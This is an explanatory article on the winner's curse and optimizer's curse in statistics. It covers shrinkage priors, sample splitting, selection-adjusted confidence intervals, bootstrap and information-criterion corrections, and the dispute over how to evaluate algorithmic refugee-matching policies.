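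The researchers also tested the adjustments on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated with new samples, comparing each estimate with the second result. The average absolute error, in thousandths, was 1.280 for the raw estimates, 1.121 with the common prior and 1.012 with the hybrid method, reductions of 12% and 21%. The repeat results are noisy too, and no adjustment could remove that part of the error, so the improvement in estimating the true effects was probably larger. However, absolute error counts underestimates and overestimates alike, so it doesn't show how much disappointment the method removed. The first paper reports that 90% intervals had 92% coverage for the raw estimates and 91% for both adjusted versions. Strong selection would normally make the raw intervals miss too often, so these experiments may not have been a severe test.

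### Whether Bayesians may ignore selection

In the normal formula, an option's adjusted estimate is the same whether it ranked first out of a hundred or was the only one measured. The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that Bayesian conclusions already take the data fully into account, so they stay the same whether the analyst picked the quantity of interest before or after seeing the results. Classical statistics, by contrast, requires an allowance for the selection. Dawid thought the Bayesian position logically sound but warned that the usual convenient priors build in an unreasonable degree of certainty. Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection: Fact or Fiction?*, notes that people generally find the position counterintuitive and considers an alternative.

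*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) illustrates this with simulated drug compounds. True effects had a variance of 1 and errors a variance of 4, so h was 0.2. In 500 runs Senn picked one of ten compounds at random, and in another 500 he picked the one with the highest measurement. For each group, he fitted a line predicting true effects from measurements. The slopes were 0.19 and 0.20, a difference due to chance. The compounds selected for their high measurements did have higher measurements, but a given measurement implied the same true effect, on average, in both groups.

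Senn's explanation is that a fully specified prior amounts to a vast amount of data. In *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (2013) he drew true values from a bell curve and found that even 1,000 of them reproduced its shape only fairly well. Someone who claims to know the whole curve is claiming to know more than anyone could learn from a thousand perfectly measured compounds, so nine more noisy measurements add nothing. Even vague priors, which carry little information about a particular effect, are "infinitely informative about themselves", as Senn puts it in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* (2012).

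Few analysts know that much, so Senn's 2008 paper adds a level of uncertainty. Compounds belong to chemical classes, and each class has an unknown average. Suppose the best compound measures 3, the others in its class average 1, the overall prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1 and the error variance is 0.5. If the analyst ignores classes, the adjusted estimate for the best compound is 2. If all the compounds in a class are equally good, the estimate is 1.3 with five compounds in the class and 1.0 with a hundred. If half the prior variance lies within classes, the estimate is 2 for any number of compounds. If three-quarters of it lies within classes, the estimate with a hundred compounds is 2.2, because the other compounds' measurements are evidence that the class is better than the prior mean, and the best compound may still differ a lot from the rest. The analyst therefore needs to know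 how the variance divides between and within classes, which would be irrelevant for a compound studied alone.

This is consistent with Dawid's argument. In Senn's formula the estimate depends on the number of rivals and their average, and once these are known it makes no difference whether the compound was the highest. But an analyst who uses only the winner's measurement will now get the wrong estimate. When Senn repeated the simulation with classes, the lines for the selected and random compounds were no longer the same. The proof requires the adjustment to use all the estimates.

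Selection does need a correction when the analyst sees only the highest of several measurements of the same thing. Senn imagines a researcher who splits 200 measurements of one treatment into ten groups of 20 and reports the highest group average. Someone who saw all ten averages could combine them, but someone who sees only the highest must allow for how the researcher picked it. Mudd and colleagues make the same distinction for online experiments. A company that tests many different changes and launches the best needs only a good prior, but one that tests a single change repeatedly and counts only the successful tests needs a further correction. With many changes, the prior already accounts for how often the true effect is high or low among those that pass. When a single change is tested repeatedly, every test measures the same true effect, so the omitted failures are also evidence about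 it.

In an invited response to Senn's 2013 post, Dawid stressed that sensitivity to the prior can be "enormously inflated" when people choose what to estimate after looking at the data, especially by optimising. A convenient prior may then lead to conclusions that nobody should believe. He and Senn therefore agree on the main point, that a Bayesian may ignore selection only if the prior is right for the options under consideration.

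### Priors for charities

Charity evaluation is a harder case because there are few past results to learn from. In a 2011 post, Karnofsky criticised donors who multiply rough guesses about each charity's effects and give to the charity with the highest result. This method gives them no reason to prefer solid estimates to wild ones. In his example, someone could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit. They guess that giving the $1,000 to medical research instead would save two lives, so ranking by estimates alone favours the research.

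Some donors try to be cautious by applying a flat discount, such as assuming that a charity wastes 75% of its money. Karnofsky thought that most such discounts were far too small. In the example with A and B, A's estimate should be cut by 80%, and a rougher estimate by more. A flat discount also cuts solid and rough estimates by the same proportion, so it cannot change their ranking.

Under the normal formula, an extravagant claim can have a lower adjusted value than a modest one if its error is also larger. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), which falls as X rises above 1. A claim of 1 is adjusted to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. Karnofsky offers this as an answer to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger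 demands a few dollars and threatens harm so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying.

The answer assumes that the error grows as fast as the claimed value and that the prior is a bell curve. If the best charities are vastly better than typical ones, true values have heavy tails, and a bell-curve prior will shrink the estimates for outstanding charities far too much. This was the case where a common prior could do more harm than good in Meta's simulations.

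Karnofsky did not think donors could usually make the adjustment with an explicit formula. A deworming charity, for example, could be compared with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charities, and nobody knew the average for any of these groups. He preferred to rely on strong evidence and on intuition, which he believed drew on more information than he could write down. Muehlhauser was more confident in a post published a month later. He imagined Karnofsky being sceptical about the astronomical value that an analysis assigned to reducing existential risk from AI, agreed that some scepticism was justified, and called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Several readers asked where the prior would come from.

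Chris Smith, who had been responsible for GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses, took up that question in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He accepts that the Bayesian remedy may be excellent for an organisation with plenty of data on its past estimates and their results. But nobody has rigorously measured the impact of most charitable programmes, and many causes are new. He argues that giving every possibility equal probability doesn't solve the problem, because ignorance is not a probability distribution. His own guess at the chance that anyone would develop whole-brain emulation (a computer copy of a human brain) in his lifetime went from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 before he settled on 1 in 1,000. He calls the remedy a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that requires something nobody has.

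Smith also doubts that Karnofsky's intuitions amount to a prior. Anyone who has a prior can draw it and do the calculation, even if they can't justify it, so if a formal calculation is rarely possible, there may be no prior. He agrees with much of Karnofsky's advice, but considers it ordinary critical thinking and worries that calling it Bayesian gives it the authority of a mathematical method.

Smith quotes a reply from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with AI risk. Soares holds that people must eventually turn all their uncertainty into probabilities because they have to act. Smith answers that he can act without using probabilities to decide. A different reply, based on the mathematics, is that taking raw estimates literally also implies a prior, and an implausible one. It means setting h to 1, as if true values varied without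 limit. This is a good argument against donors who rank charities by raw estimates, but it doesn't apply to Smith, who also rejects that practice.

An analyst who can't defend any single prior can still try a range of them. In the table for A and B, B is worth between 1.6 and 2.0 under every prior, while A is worth between 0.6 and 2.9. A donor could prefer B because its value depends little on an assumption nobody can check. Choosing B gives up A's possible advantage, and this approach doesn't help if every option is as uncertain as A, which is the situation that worries Smith most.

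Smith offers no formula of his own. He recommends looking for options that seem good under several models or to experts who think in different ways, though this helps less if the models share errors. He also favours programmes whose results donors can observe. An evaluator would need a record of such results, kept alongside the original estimates, to learn a prior as Meta did.

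## Correcting the winner's estimate without a prior

Shrinkage needs a prior, and a badly fitting one can leave much of the error uncorrected. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) simulated the choice of neighbourhoods with good prospects for children in 50 American commuting zones. Intervals based on a fitted bell-curve prior contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the zone. Several other methods correct the winner's estimate without assuming anything about how true values vary. But they need data for estimating how large the errors are, such as results from a trial with many participants, so they are of little use to a donor who has one rough guess per charity.

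### Choosing on one half of the data

The simplest of these methods is sample splitting:

1. Divide the observations on each option at random into two halves.
2. Choose the option with the highest average in the first half.
3. Ignore that average, and report the chosen option's average in the second half.

Luck in the first half of the data affects which option wins, but it has no effect on the second half. The winner's second-half average is therefore unbiased, and the expected disappointment is zero. The bias returns if a firm also selects on the second half, for example by dropping the winner when its second-half average is low or by repeating the split until it likes the answer.

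Splitting the observations makes each estimate less precise. Suppose one option is worth 1 and another 0, and the average of all the observations on either option has a standard error of 1. An average of half the observations on an option then has a standard error of 1.41.

| | All data for both tasks | Half to choose, half to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Better option chosen | 76% | 69% |
| Average estimate of the chosen option | 1.20 | 0.69 |
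| Average true value of the chosen option | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Expected disappointment | 0.44 | 0 |
| Average regret | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Typical error of the estimate (root mean square) | 1.00 | 1.41 |

The regret figures follow from a formula that Berman and colleagues give for two options:

average regret = gap × Φ(−gap / standard error of the difference)

Halving the data raises the standard error of the difference from 1.41 to 2, which makes a wrong choice more likely. It also makes the estimate less precise. In this example the split estimate is right on average but usually further from the truth than the biased one. With ten equally good options, the bias is larger and splitting gives the smaller typical error, 1.41 against 1.65.

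Using only half the data to choose can make the choice much worse. Andrews and colleagues ran simulations based on JOBSTART, a 1980s job-training experiment for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites. Choosing a site using half the data lowered the average earnings gain at the chosen site by $514, more than a quarter of the gain from choosing with all the data.

Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision by also choosing on the second half and estimating on the first, then averaging the two estimates. If the halves pick different options, the average doesn't estimate the value of either one. A firm might also choose using all the data and use a split estimate only as its forecast. In the example, that forecast would be slightly too low, 0.69 for a choice worth 0.76, because it reflects the poorer choices made with half the data.

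### Intervals that allow for having won

Andrews and colleagues keep all the data and correct for the selection mathematically. If the estimates are independent and normal, the winner's estimate comes from a bell curve cut off below the runner-up's estimate, because a lower estimate would not have won. For any possible true value, the analyst can calculate the probability that this truncated curve produces an estimate at least as high as the one observed. The corrected estimate is the true value that makes this probability 50%. The 95% confidence interval runs from the value that makes it 2.5% to the value that makes it 97.5%.

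If the winner's estimate is 3 with a standard error of 1, the ordinary interval is 1.04 to 4.96. The corrected results depend on how close the runner-up came:

| Runner-up's estimate | Corrected estimate | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.96 to 4.96 |
| 2 | 2.69 | −0.93 to 4.93 |
| 2.9 | −3.84 | −33.9 to 4.05 |

The correction is negligible when the runner-up's estimate is far below the winner's, but the interval becomes enormous when the two are close. A very poor option would rarely win, but when it did, its estimate would be just above the cut-off, so an estimate there cannot rule out extremely low true values. Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018), in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints*, prove that intervals of this type can have infinite expected length, although a particular interval may well be short.

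The intervals are wide because they meet a strong requirement called conditional coverage. Among all the repetitions in which a particular option wins, the interval must contain that option's true value 95% of the time. Unconditional coverage requires 95% only on average over all repetitions, whichever option wins. The Bonferroni correction is the standard way to achieve unconditional coverage. It widens every option's interval until all of them are likely to contain their true values at once, so the winner's interval has the required coverage however the optimiser chose. With normal errors, the interval extends 2.81 standard errors either side for ten options and 4.06 for a thousand, compared with 1.96 for an option fixed in advance. In the near-tie above, the Bonferroni interval would run from 0.76 to 5.24.

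Intervals with unconditional coverage can still miss too often when the wrong option wins. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated one option worth 4 and others worth 0, with a standard error of 1, and calculated 90% Bonferroni intervals. These contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when an option worth 0 won. The decision-maker is therefore overconfident precisely when the choice was wrong. Andrews and colleagues nevertheless recommend unconditional coverage unless there is a specific need for conditional coverage. A company that wants its forecasts to hold up across many decisions can accept an average guarantee, but a regulator assessing one drug because it won a trial has reason to want a conditional one.

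Their compromise, the hybrid interval, starts with a very cautious Bonferroni-type interval, then applies the truncation method assuming that the true value lies inside it. The result is never longer than the cautious interval, but it guarantees only unconditional coverage. In the neighbourhood data, the ordinary estimate of how much the selected areas raise a child's adult income rank was 12.3 percentile points, with an average interval width of 1.1. The hybrid method gave 10.3 points with a width of 3.6, and the conditional method gave 8.2 points with a width of 21.5.

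In the original JOBSTART results, by contrast, the corrections changed almost nothing. A site in San Jose had raised earnings by more than $6,500 while the other 12 showed little effect, and a later attempt to copy its programme at 12 new sites produced an estimated loss of $1,135. San Jose was so far ahead that the conditional and hybrid methods moved its estimate by at most $3, and Andrews and colleagues concluded that the programme's effect really had differed between the two studies, rather than that selection explained the gap. They had to reconstruct the standard errors, which would need to be 1.72 times as large to overturn this result. A prior fitted to the 13 sites would have pulled San Jose's estimate towards the rest, but the truncation method uses only the distance to the runner-up and does not account for how unusual such a large effect would be.

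Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, improve on Bonferroni by discounting options that had no realistic chance of winning. Let S(r) be the chance that one option's error exceeds r in either direction. For a 95% interval, the distance r from the winner's estimate down to the lower limit solves

sum over all options of S(max(r, (gap − r)/3)) = 0.05

where an option's gap is how far its estimate lies below the winner's. An option close to the winner contributes S(r), as it would under Bonferroni, while a distant one contributes almost nothing. If only five of a hundred options are in contention and the rest are far behind, the interval extends about 2.58 standard errors instead of 3.48. If no other option is close, it shrinks to the ordinary interval, and it is never wider than Bonferroni's. The method needs only a limit on how often errors of a given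 size occur, so the errors may be correlated and need not be normal. Its guarantee is unconditional.

Adding a little randomness to the choice can also shorten conditional intervals. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) pick an option at random, with probabilities that rise steeply with the estimates. A narrow win is then less informative about the winner's error, because the option could also have been picked if its estimate had been slightly below the highest. In their main simulation, the chosen options scored nearly as well as the top-ranked ones, and truncation intervals were about six times as long as theirs.

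### Bootstrap corrections

The bootstrap estimates the disappointment by repeating the selection on resampled data. In each round, the program draws a new data set of the same size from the observed data, with repetition allowed, and picks the option with the highest average. It records how far that average exceeds the same option's average in the original data. After many rounds, it subtracts the mean excess from the original winner's estimate. Xu, Thomadsen and Zhang (2025), in *The Winner's Curse in Data-Driven Decision-Making*, apply the approach to marketing decisions.

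The bootstrap uses the original estimates as the true values, which causes trouble when options are nearly tied. Two equally good options will almost always have different estimates, so one appears better in the resampled data, and the selection looks less error-prone than it was. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the true disappointment is 0.56, but the bootstrap removes only 0.40 on average. More data shrinks both figures in proportion, so the bootstrap still misses the same share. Variants that draw smaller samples can fix this in theory, but Berman and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the sample size chosen and that small samples often overcorrected.

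### Optimising over a sample average

The same bias arises when the options form a continuous range and an optimiser searches for the setting with the best average result on past data. Suppose an electricity supplier must commit to an amount of power for tomorrow, and its cost is the square of the difference between that amount and demand. Demand has a variance of 100, and the supplier has records for ten days. The average demand over those days is the commitment that would have cost least.

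On average, that commitment costs 90 a day over the ten recorded days and 110 a day on new days. Of the 110, 100 comes from the variation in demand and 10 from the error in the commitment. For any commitment fixed in advance, the ten-day average is an unbiased estimate of the cost on new days. But the supplier chose the commitment that best fitted those ten days, so the estimate is on average 20 too low.

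Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive a correction for such cases:

corrected cost = in-sample cost − (1/n) × average of (slope × influence)

The average runs over the n data points. The slope is how fast the cost on one data point changes as the decision changes, and the influence is how far that data point pulls the decision. The product is negative when a data point pulls the decision in the direction that lowers its own cost, and subtracting it raises the estimate. When the optimiser simply minimises the sample average without constraints, the amount added is

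(1/n) × Tr(I⁻¹J)

Here I is the curvature of the expected cost at the best decision, J is the average of the squared slopes, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix when the decision has several dimensions. For the supplier, I is 2 and J is 400, so the correction is 400/(2 × 10), or 20. The supplier must estimate J from the same ten days and adds 18 on average, giving 108 instead of 110. The remaining error shrinks faster than 1/n as data accumulate.

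The correction tends to be large when the decision has many adjustable parameters, because single data points can then change the decision a lot. Constraints make the correction smaller. The Akaike information criterion, which statisticians use to compare models, is a special case of this correction.

Cross-validation, the usual alternative, repeatedly fits the decision on part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the supplier fits on eight days and tests on the other two in rotation, the average result is 112.5, which is slightly too pessimistic because eight days support a worse decision than ten. Leaving out one day at a time gives 111.1 but requires a new optimisation for every data point, whereas the formula requires none. Iyengar and colleagues used their criterion to decide how cautious a portfolio should be in a test with 40 assets and 100 observations. The criterion tracked true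 performance closely enough to find the best setting, while the raw average was too optimistic and five-fold cross-validation too pessimistic. The formula does not apply directly to linear problems, where the cost has no curvature, but Iyengar and colleagues extend it to them by adding a smoothing term.

### Changing the forecast or the decision

*Valuing Winners* compares most of these corrections on three measures: disappointment, which it calls the selected error; the global error, which is the winning estimate minus the best option's true value; and regret. Berman and colleagues ran 20,000 simulated experiments for each combination of settings, with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants. They expressed the gap between treatments as a share of the standard deviation of individual outcomes, and recommend the following methods for reducing average error:

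| Gap between treatments | Selected error | Global error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Any method |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| 0.8 | No correction | No correction | No correction |

These thresholds suit small experiments. The size of the gap matters relative to the standard error, and with millions of users a gap of 0.05 would be unmistakable. In simulations modelled on a commercial testing platform, where 82% of the variants had no effect, cross-fitting had the least bias when there were few variants. Shrinkage and the bootstrap became competitive as the number of variants grew. For confidence intervals, the paper recommends a new method based on empirical likelihood, whose coverage stayed close to the intended level in nearly all settings.

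The uncorrected estimates had the lowest regret because they use all the data to rank the options. A bootstrap correction keeps that ranking and changes only the winner's forecast. This is enough for an agency that has already decided to adopt the best of several programmes and needs to budget for the results.

Correcting the winner's estimate can change the decision when the winner must also beat something outside the comparison. If switching to a new web page costs the equivalent of 2 units and correction lowers the winning page's estimated gain from 2.5 to 1.8, the firm should keep the old page. But correction usually makes the estimate more variable, and Berman and colleagues warn that a firm may then be unable to show that a good new page is worth the cost.

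All these methods assume that each option's estimate is unbiased before anyone chooses. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) note in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that this holds in an A/B test with a fixed list of options, each of which would be applied to everyone, because a sample average is an unbiased estimate of the population average. The assumption often fails when a model predicts how each person would respond to each option, and then even sample splitting can leave the winner's estimate too high.

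## When the model errs where the optimiser searches

The corrections described so far deal with random error, which would change if someone collected the data again. A model can also make systematic errors that would largely persist in new data. These errors are often largest in situations that the training data rarely cover. Because the situations are rare, the errors may have little effect on the model's average accuracy, but an optimiser that searches for high predictions can repeatedly pick options with these errors.

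The problem mainly affects policies, which are rules that assign an action to each case, such as a treatment to each patient. A patient receives one treatment, so nobody observes how the others would have worked. Analysts therefore often train a model on past cases, use it to predict the missing outcomes, and report the average prediction for the actions their policy would take. Bastani and colleagues call this model-based evaluation and show that it can produce estimates of large gains that don't exist.

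### Residuals of the chosen actions

A prediction's residual is the predicted value minus the true value. The bias of a model-based evaluation is the average residual over the actions that the policy assigns:

bias = average over cases of (predicted value − true value of the assigned action)

Accuracy tests average a model's errors over the actions people took in the past, rather than those the optimiser chooses. Suppose each person could receive any of 20 actions, all equally good and equally common in the historical data. A model predicts 19 of them correctly and overstates the other by 20 points. Its average error on past cases is one point, but the optimiser gives everyone the overstated action, so the evaluation is 20 points too high.

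Fresh data helps if the model overestimated that action because of luck in the training data, since sample splitting then removes the bias. If the cause was the form of the model, a second model of the same kind will overestimate the same action even when trained on new data. Bastani and colleagues show that the bias can survive even if an analyst uses four separate data sets: one to train a model, one to choose a policy with it, one to train a second model and one to evaluate the policy. The two models then agree because they share the same error, so their agreement is no evidence that either is right.

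### A straight line fitted to a peak

The simplest of their two constructions has no random error at all. An action is a number t between 0 and 1, such as the dose of a drug. Its true value rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak at t₀, then falls in a straight line to 0 at t = 1. An analyst has unlimited data, with all doses equally common, and fits a straight line through the origin. The model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the true relation however much data it gets. If the peak value is 100, the best-fitting line is

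predicted value = 50 × (1 + t₀) × t

This line keeps rising, so the optimiser picks t = 1, which is worth nothing. The average squared error of the line is 10,000 × ε(4 − ε)/12, where ε = 1 − t₀ is the width of the region in which the true value falls. The closer the peak is to 1, the better the line fits and the more the optimiser expects from the worthless action:

| Position of the peak, t₀ | Typical error of the model (root mean square) | Predicted value at t = 1 | True value at t = 1 |
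|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38.2 | 75.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 18.0 | 95.0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 5.8 | 99.5 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 1.8 | 99.95 | 0 |

In the last row, the model is nearly perfect on average, yet the disappointment is almost 100. The regret is 100 because the optimiser could have chosen the peak. Splitting the data does not change these results, since every large sample gives the same line.

The model is miscalibrated at the top of its range, where a prediction of 99.5 can go with a true value of 0, although a test that grouped the predictions into broad bands could easily miss this. Bastani and colleagues call the model calibrated because its average error is so small. They concede that such a sudden collapse in the true value is unlikely in practice, but their example needed one because it has only one dimension. With many personal characteristics and many possible actions, a simple model will overstate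 the value of some combinations and understate others, and the optimiser can find the overstated ones even without a sudden collapse.

### A penalty that divides an effect

A more flexible model avoids misspecification but needs regularisation, a restraint that stops it from fitting noise. The other construction shows that regularisation can also cause the bias. An agency places people in location A or location B. Each person has a score x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their outcome is bx plus noise wherever they go. No placement policy can therefore improve the average. The analyst fits

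prediction = β₁t + β₂x + β₃tx

where t is 1 for location B and 0 for location A. This model can represent the truth, which is β₂ = b with the other two coefficients at zero.

In the past the agency sent nearly everyone to B. For these people t is 1, so x and tx are the same number, and the analyst can learn from their data only that β₂ and β₃ add up to b. The analyst uses ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. That sum is b² if one coefficient is b and the other is 0, but only b²/2 if each is b/2, so ridge regression sets both to about b/2.

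| | Location B | Location A |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | bx | bx |
| Predicted outcome | bx | bx/2 |

The predictions for B are right. For A they are too low when x is positive and too high when x is negative. The optimiser sends people with positive scores to B and people with negative scores to A, where the model wrongly predicts that their losses will be halved. Half of all people have negative scores, the average size of those scores is √(2/π), and the model overstates each such person's outcome by b/2 times the size of the score. The bias is therefore

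½ × (b/2) × √(2/π) = b/(2√(2π)) ≈ 0.2b

The whole predicted gain is false. The model is still calibrated on the historical data, because nearly all of its past predictions concern B. It is also stable, because a second model trained on new data divides b in the same way and predicts the same gain.

The result depends on the penalty being strong relative to the share of people in A. In Bastani and colleagues' theorem, the penalty is at least 64 times that share. If the share stays fixed and the analyst weakens the penalty as data accumulate, the bias eventually disappears.

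Regularisation can also make a model too pessimistic. Suppose B still gives people bx but everyone in A gets 0. The historical data would look almost the same, ridge regression would again divide b equally, and the optimiser would choose the same policy. The predicted gain would still be 0.2b, but the true gain would be 0.4b, because people with negative scores would avoid their losses in A. An analyst with few records from A can hardly tell whether the policy is worth nothing or twice what the model predicts.

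### How common model-based evaluation is

To find out how often researchers rely on such evaluations, Bastani and colleagues searched the 2015 to 2024 issues of the journal *Management Science*. A language model narrowed 875 search results to 111 based on their titles and abstracts. The team read those papers and kept the 55 that estimated a model from data, used it to optimise a decision and reported an improvement.

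Of the 55 papers, 53 used a model to evaluate the improvement, and 35 of those 53 used the same model they had used to choose the decision. Only four trained an evaluation model on separate data. Many papers gave no justification. Those that did most often cited the model's accuracy (25 papers) or its stability (19), and seven cited calibration. Nine reported confidence intervals, none of which accounted for the optimisation. Simple models such as linear regression were much more common than machine learning, which only five papers used.

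The survey covers only papers in one journal that presented an improvement as a main result. It counts how many used a method that can mislead, but doesn't measure how much any paper overstated its gains.

### Weighting the outcomes that did occur

Inverse probability weighting evaluates a policy without a model. It uses only the past cases in which people happened to receive the action the policy would have assigned, and divides each outcome by the probability of that action. If an action had a one-in-five chance, each person who received it counts as five people.

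Suppose an agency placed 100 people at random, each with a 20% chance of going to town A and an 80% chance of going to town B. Someone then proposes sending younger people to A and older people to B.

| | Placed in A | Found work in A | Placed in B | Found work in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 10 | 4 | 40 | 14 |
| Older people | 10 | 3 | 40 | 12 |

In all, 33 people found work. The proposed policy matches the actual placement of the 10 younger people in A and the 40 older people in B. The weighted estimate is

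(4/0.2 + 12/0.8) / 100 = (20 + 15) / 100 = 35%

so the estimated gain is two percentage points. On average over repeated random placements, this method gives the right answer, provided that the analyst knows the probabilities, every action in the policy had some chance of occurring, and nobody used these outcomes to choose the policy.

The doubly robust version starts from a model's predictions for the policy's actions, then corrects them using the weighted prediction errors in the matching cases. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of younger people would find work in A and 30% of older people in B. The model-based estimate is 45%. At the predicted rate, 6 of the 10 younger people in A would have found work, but only 4 did. Dividing the difference of −2 by 0.2 gives −10, which lowers the estimate to 35%. The prediction for older people in B matched the outcomes, so it needs no correction.

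The estimate is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it is right if either the probabilities or the model is right. When the probabilities are known, a bad model causes no bias, and a good one reduces the effect of chance. If 15 younger people had ended up in A instead of 10, and 6 of them had found work, plain weighting would have given 45%. With a model that correctly predicted 40% for younger people in A, the doubly robust estimate would have stayed at 35%. A common variant of plain weighting, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of people, would have given 36%.

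Weighting becomes less precise as the number of actions grows, because fewer people have received the action that a new policy would choose for them. With two equally likely locations and 1,000 people, about 500 have the placement that the new policy would give them. With 43 equally likely locations, only about 23 do. An estimated employment rate near 34% then has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for two locations. The variance of the estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions.

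Bastani and colleagues argue that the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data. Tens of thousands of records can be enough to train a model that passes the usual tests but too few for weighting to give a precise estimate. The gain estimated with the model then appears stable, and the unbiased estimate from weighting is too noisy to reveal any error in it.

### The dispute over refugee matching

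Refugee resettlement is such a case. In 2018 Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, proposed using machine learning to decide where in a country refugees should live. For each location in the United States, they trained a separate model to predict who would have a job 90 days after arrival. An algorithm then placed families to maximise predicted employment, without sending more families to any location than it had actually received. For 919 refugees who could have gone anywhere, predicted employment was 48%, compared with 34% under the actual placements, a gain of about 41%. In Switzerland, predicted third-year employment was 26%, compared with 15%, a gain of about 73%. The researchers used models to estimate both gains, and called for a randomised trial.

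Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of the American data in which no gain was possible. Each refugee's chance of finding work was the average of a personal score and a location score. No one was especially suited to a particular location, so rearranging people among locations with fixed capacities could not change the expected employment rate. They trained models on 33,000 artificial refugees, placed another 1,000 among 43 locations and repeated the exercise 250 times. Gradient-boosted trees, the type of model used in the 2018 paper, predicted gains of around 60%.

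Two other types, a penalised regression and a set of random forests, produced smaller false gains, though their ranking changed under other settings. The researchers also tried a check that Narges Ahani and colleagues had used for a similar placement system in 2021. It evaluates the placements with models trained on resampled versions of the data. With this check, the false gain stayed as large as before for the penalised regression, fell but was still large for boosted trees, and nearly vanished for the random forests. Inverse probability weighting was right on average, but its results varied too much from run to run to be useful.

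The 60% figure reflects both systematic error and luck in the training data. Luck contributed because the same model chose and evaluated the placements, and the resampled data sets shared much of that luck. Evaluation models trained on entirely new data would have separated the two causes, but the simulation did not include any.

Bastani and colleagues sent their critique to both refugee-matching teams before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, where they used weighting methods to re-evaluate the same American data, models and placements from 2018. They pooled refugees who arrived between late 2015 and the third quarter of 2016. They argue that officers placed these refugees in a way unrelated to their job prospects, so each location's share of arrivals can serve as the probability of being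 sent there.

They also tried two ways of reducing the noise. One was a "local" doubly robust estimate, which replaces the overall probability of a location with the share of the people recommended for that location who had actually gone there. The other was to treat all locations that received less than 1% of refugees as one location, both when placing people and when evaluating the result. A further analysis used all arrivals in 2016 and a different type of model. The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The actual employment rate was about 34% in each case.

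| Method | Original data | Original data, small locations combined | 2016 data, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 13.2 | 12.5 | 8.4 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Doubly robust, local | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) | 14.7 (5.1 to 24.3) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |

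Across ten versions of the analysis, all 30 weighted estimates were positive, ranging from 1.6 to 20.7 points. These estimates are not independent, because they are based on largely the same refugees. The model-based estimates were sometimes higher than the weighted ones and sometimes lower.

Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive their original results. The weighted estimates make it unlikely that the whole gain was illusory, especially when the small locations are combined, but the intervals are too wide to show that the original figure was accurate. On the original data, the interval from plain weighting includes both no gain and a gain twice the published size. The local estimate is more precise, but if nobody recommended for a location went there, it has no outcomes for correcting the model's predictions for that location.

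Bastani and colleagues have shown that the 2018 method can produce an estimated gain of the published size when the true gain is zero, so the published figure was weak evidence on its own. But they say their simulations do not prove the real policies ineffective. Their artificial refugees were not especially suited to any location, whereas the 2018 paper found, for example, that speaking French helped refugees more in French-speaking parts of Switzerland.

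Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularisation may have protected them. If some people really suit some locations better and a cautious model understates the differences, the predicted gain can be too small, as in the variation on the ridge example. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how much people's suitability really differs between locations, which the historical data measure poorly.

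A randomised trial avoids the problem of missing outcomes because it compares people who actually received different placements. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports the first such trial for refugee matching. Between 2020 and 2023, the Swiss migration authority randomly gave about 2,000 refugee cases, each a person or family, either an algorithmic recommendation or one drawn to resemble the usual procedure. Neither the refugees nor the placement officers knew which kind of recommendation a case had received, and the officers followed about 97% of the recommendations. Both groups had the same quotas for each canton (a Swiss region), so the algorithm could not gain by sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs.

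Over the first three years, refugees in the comparison group worked in 22.3% of months. The algorithm raised this by 2.2 percentage points, or about 10%, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 4.33 points. For cases placed in 2022 and 2023, after the worst of the pandemic, the gain was 3.9 points, or about 17%, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

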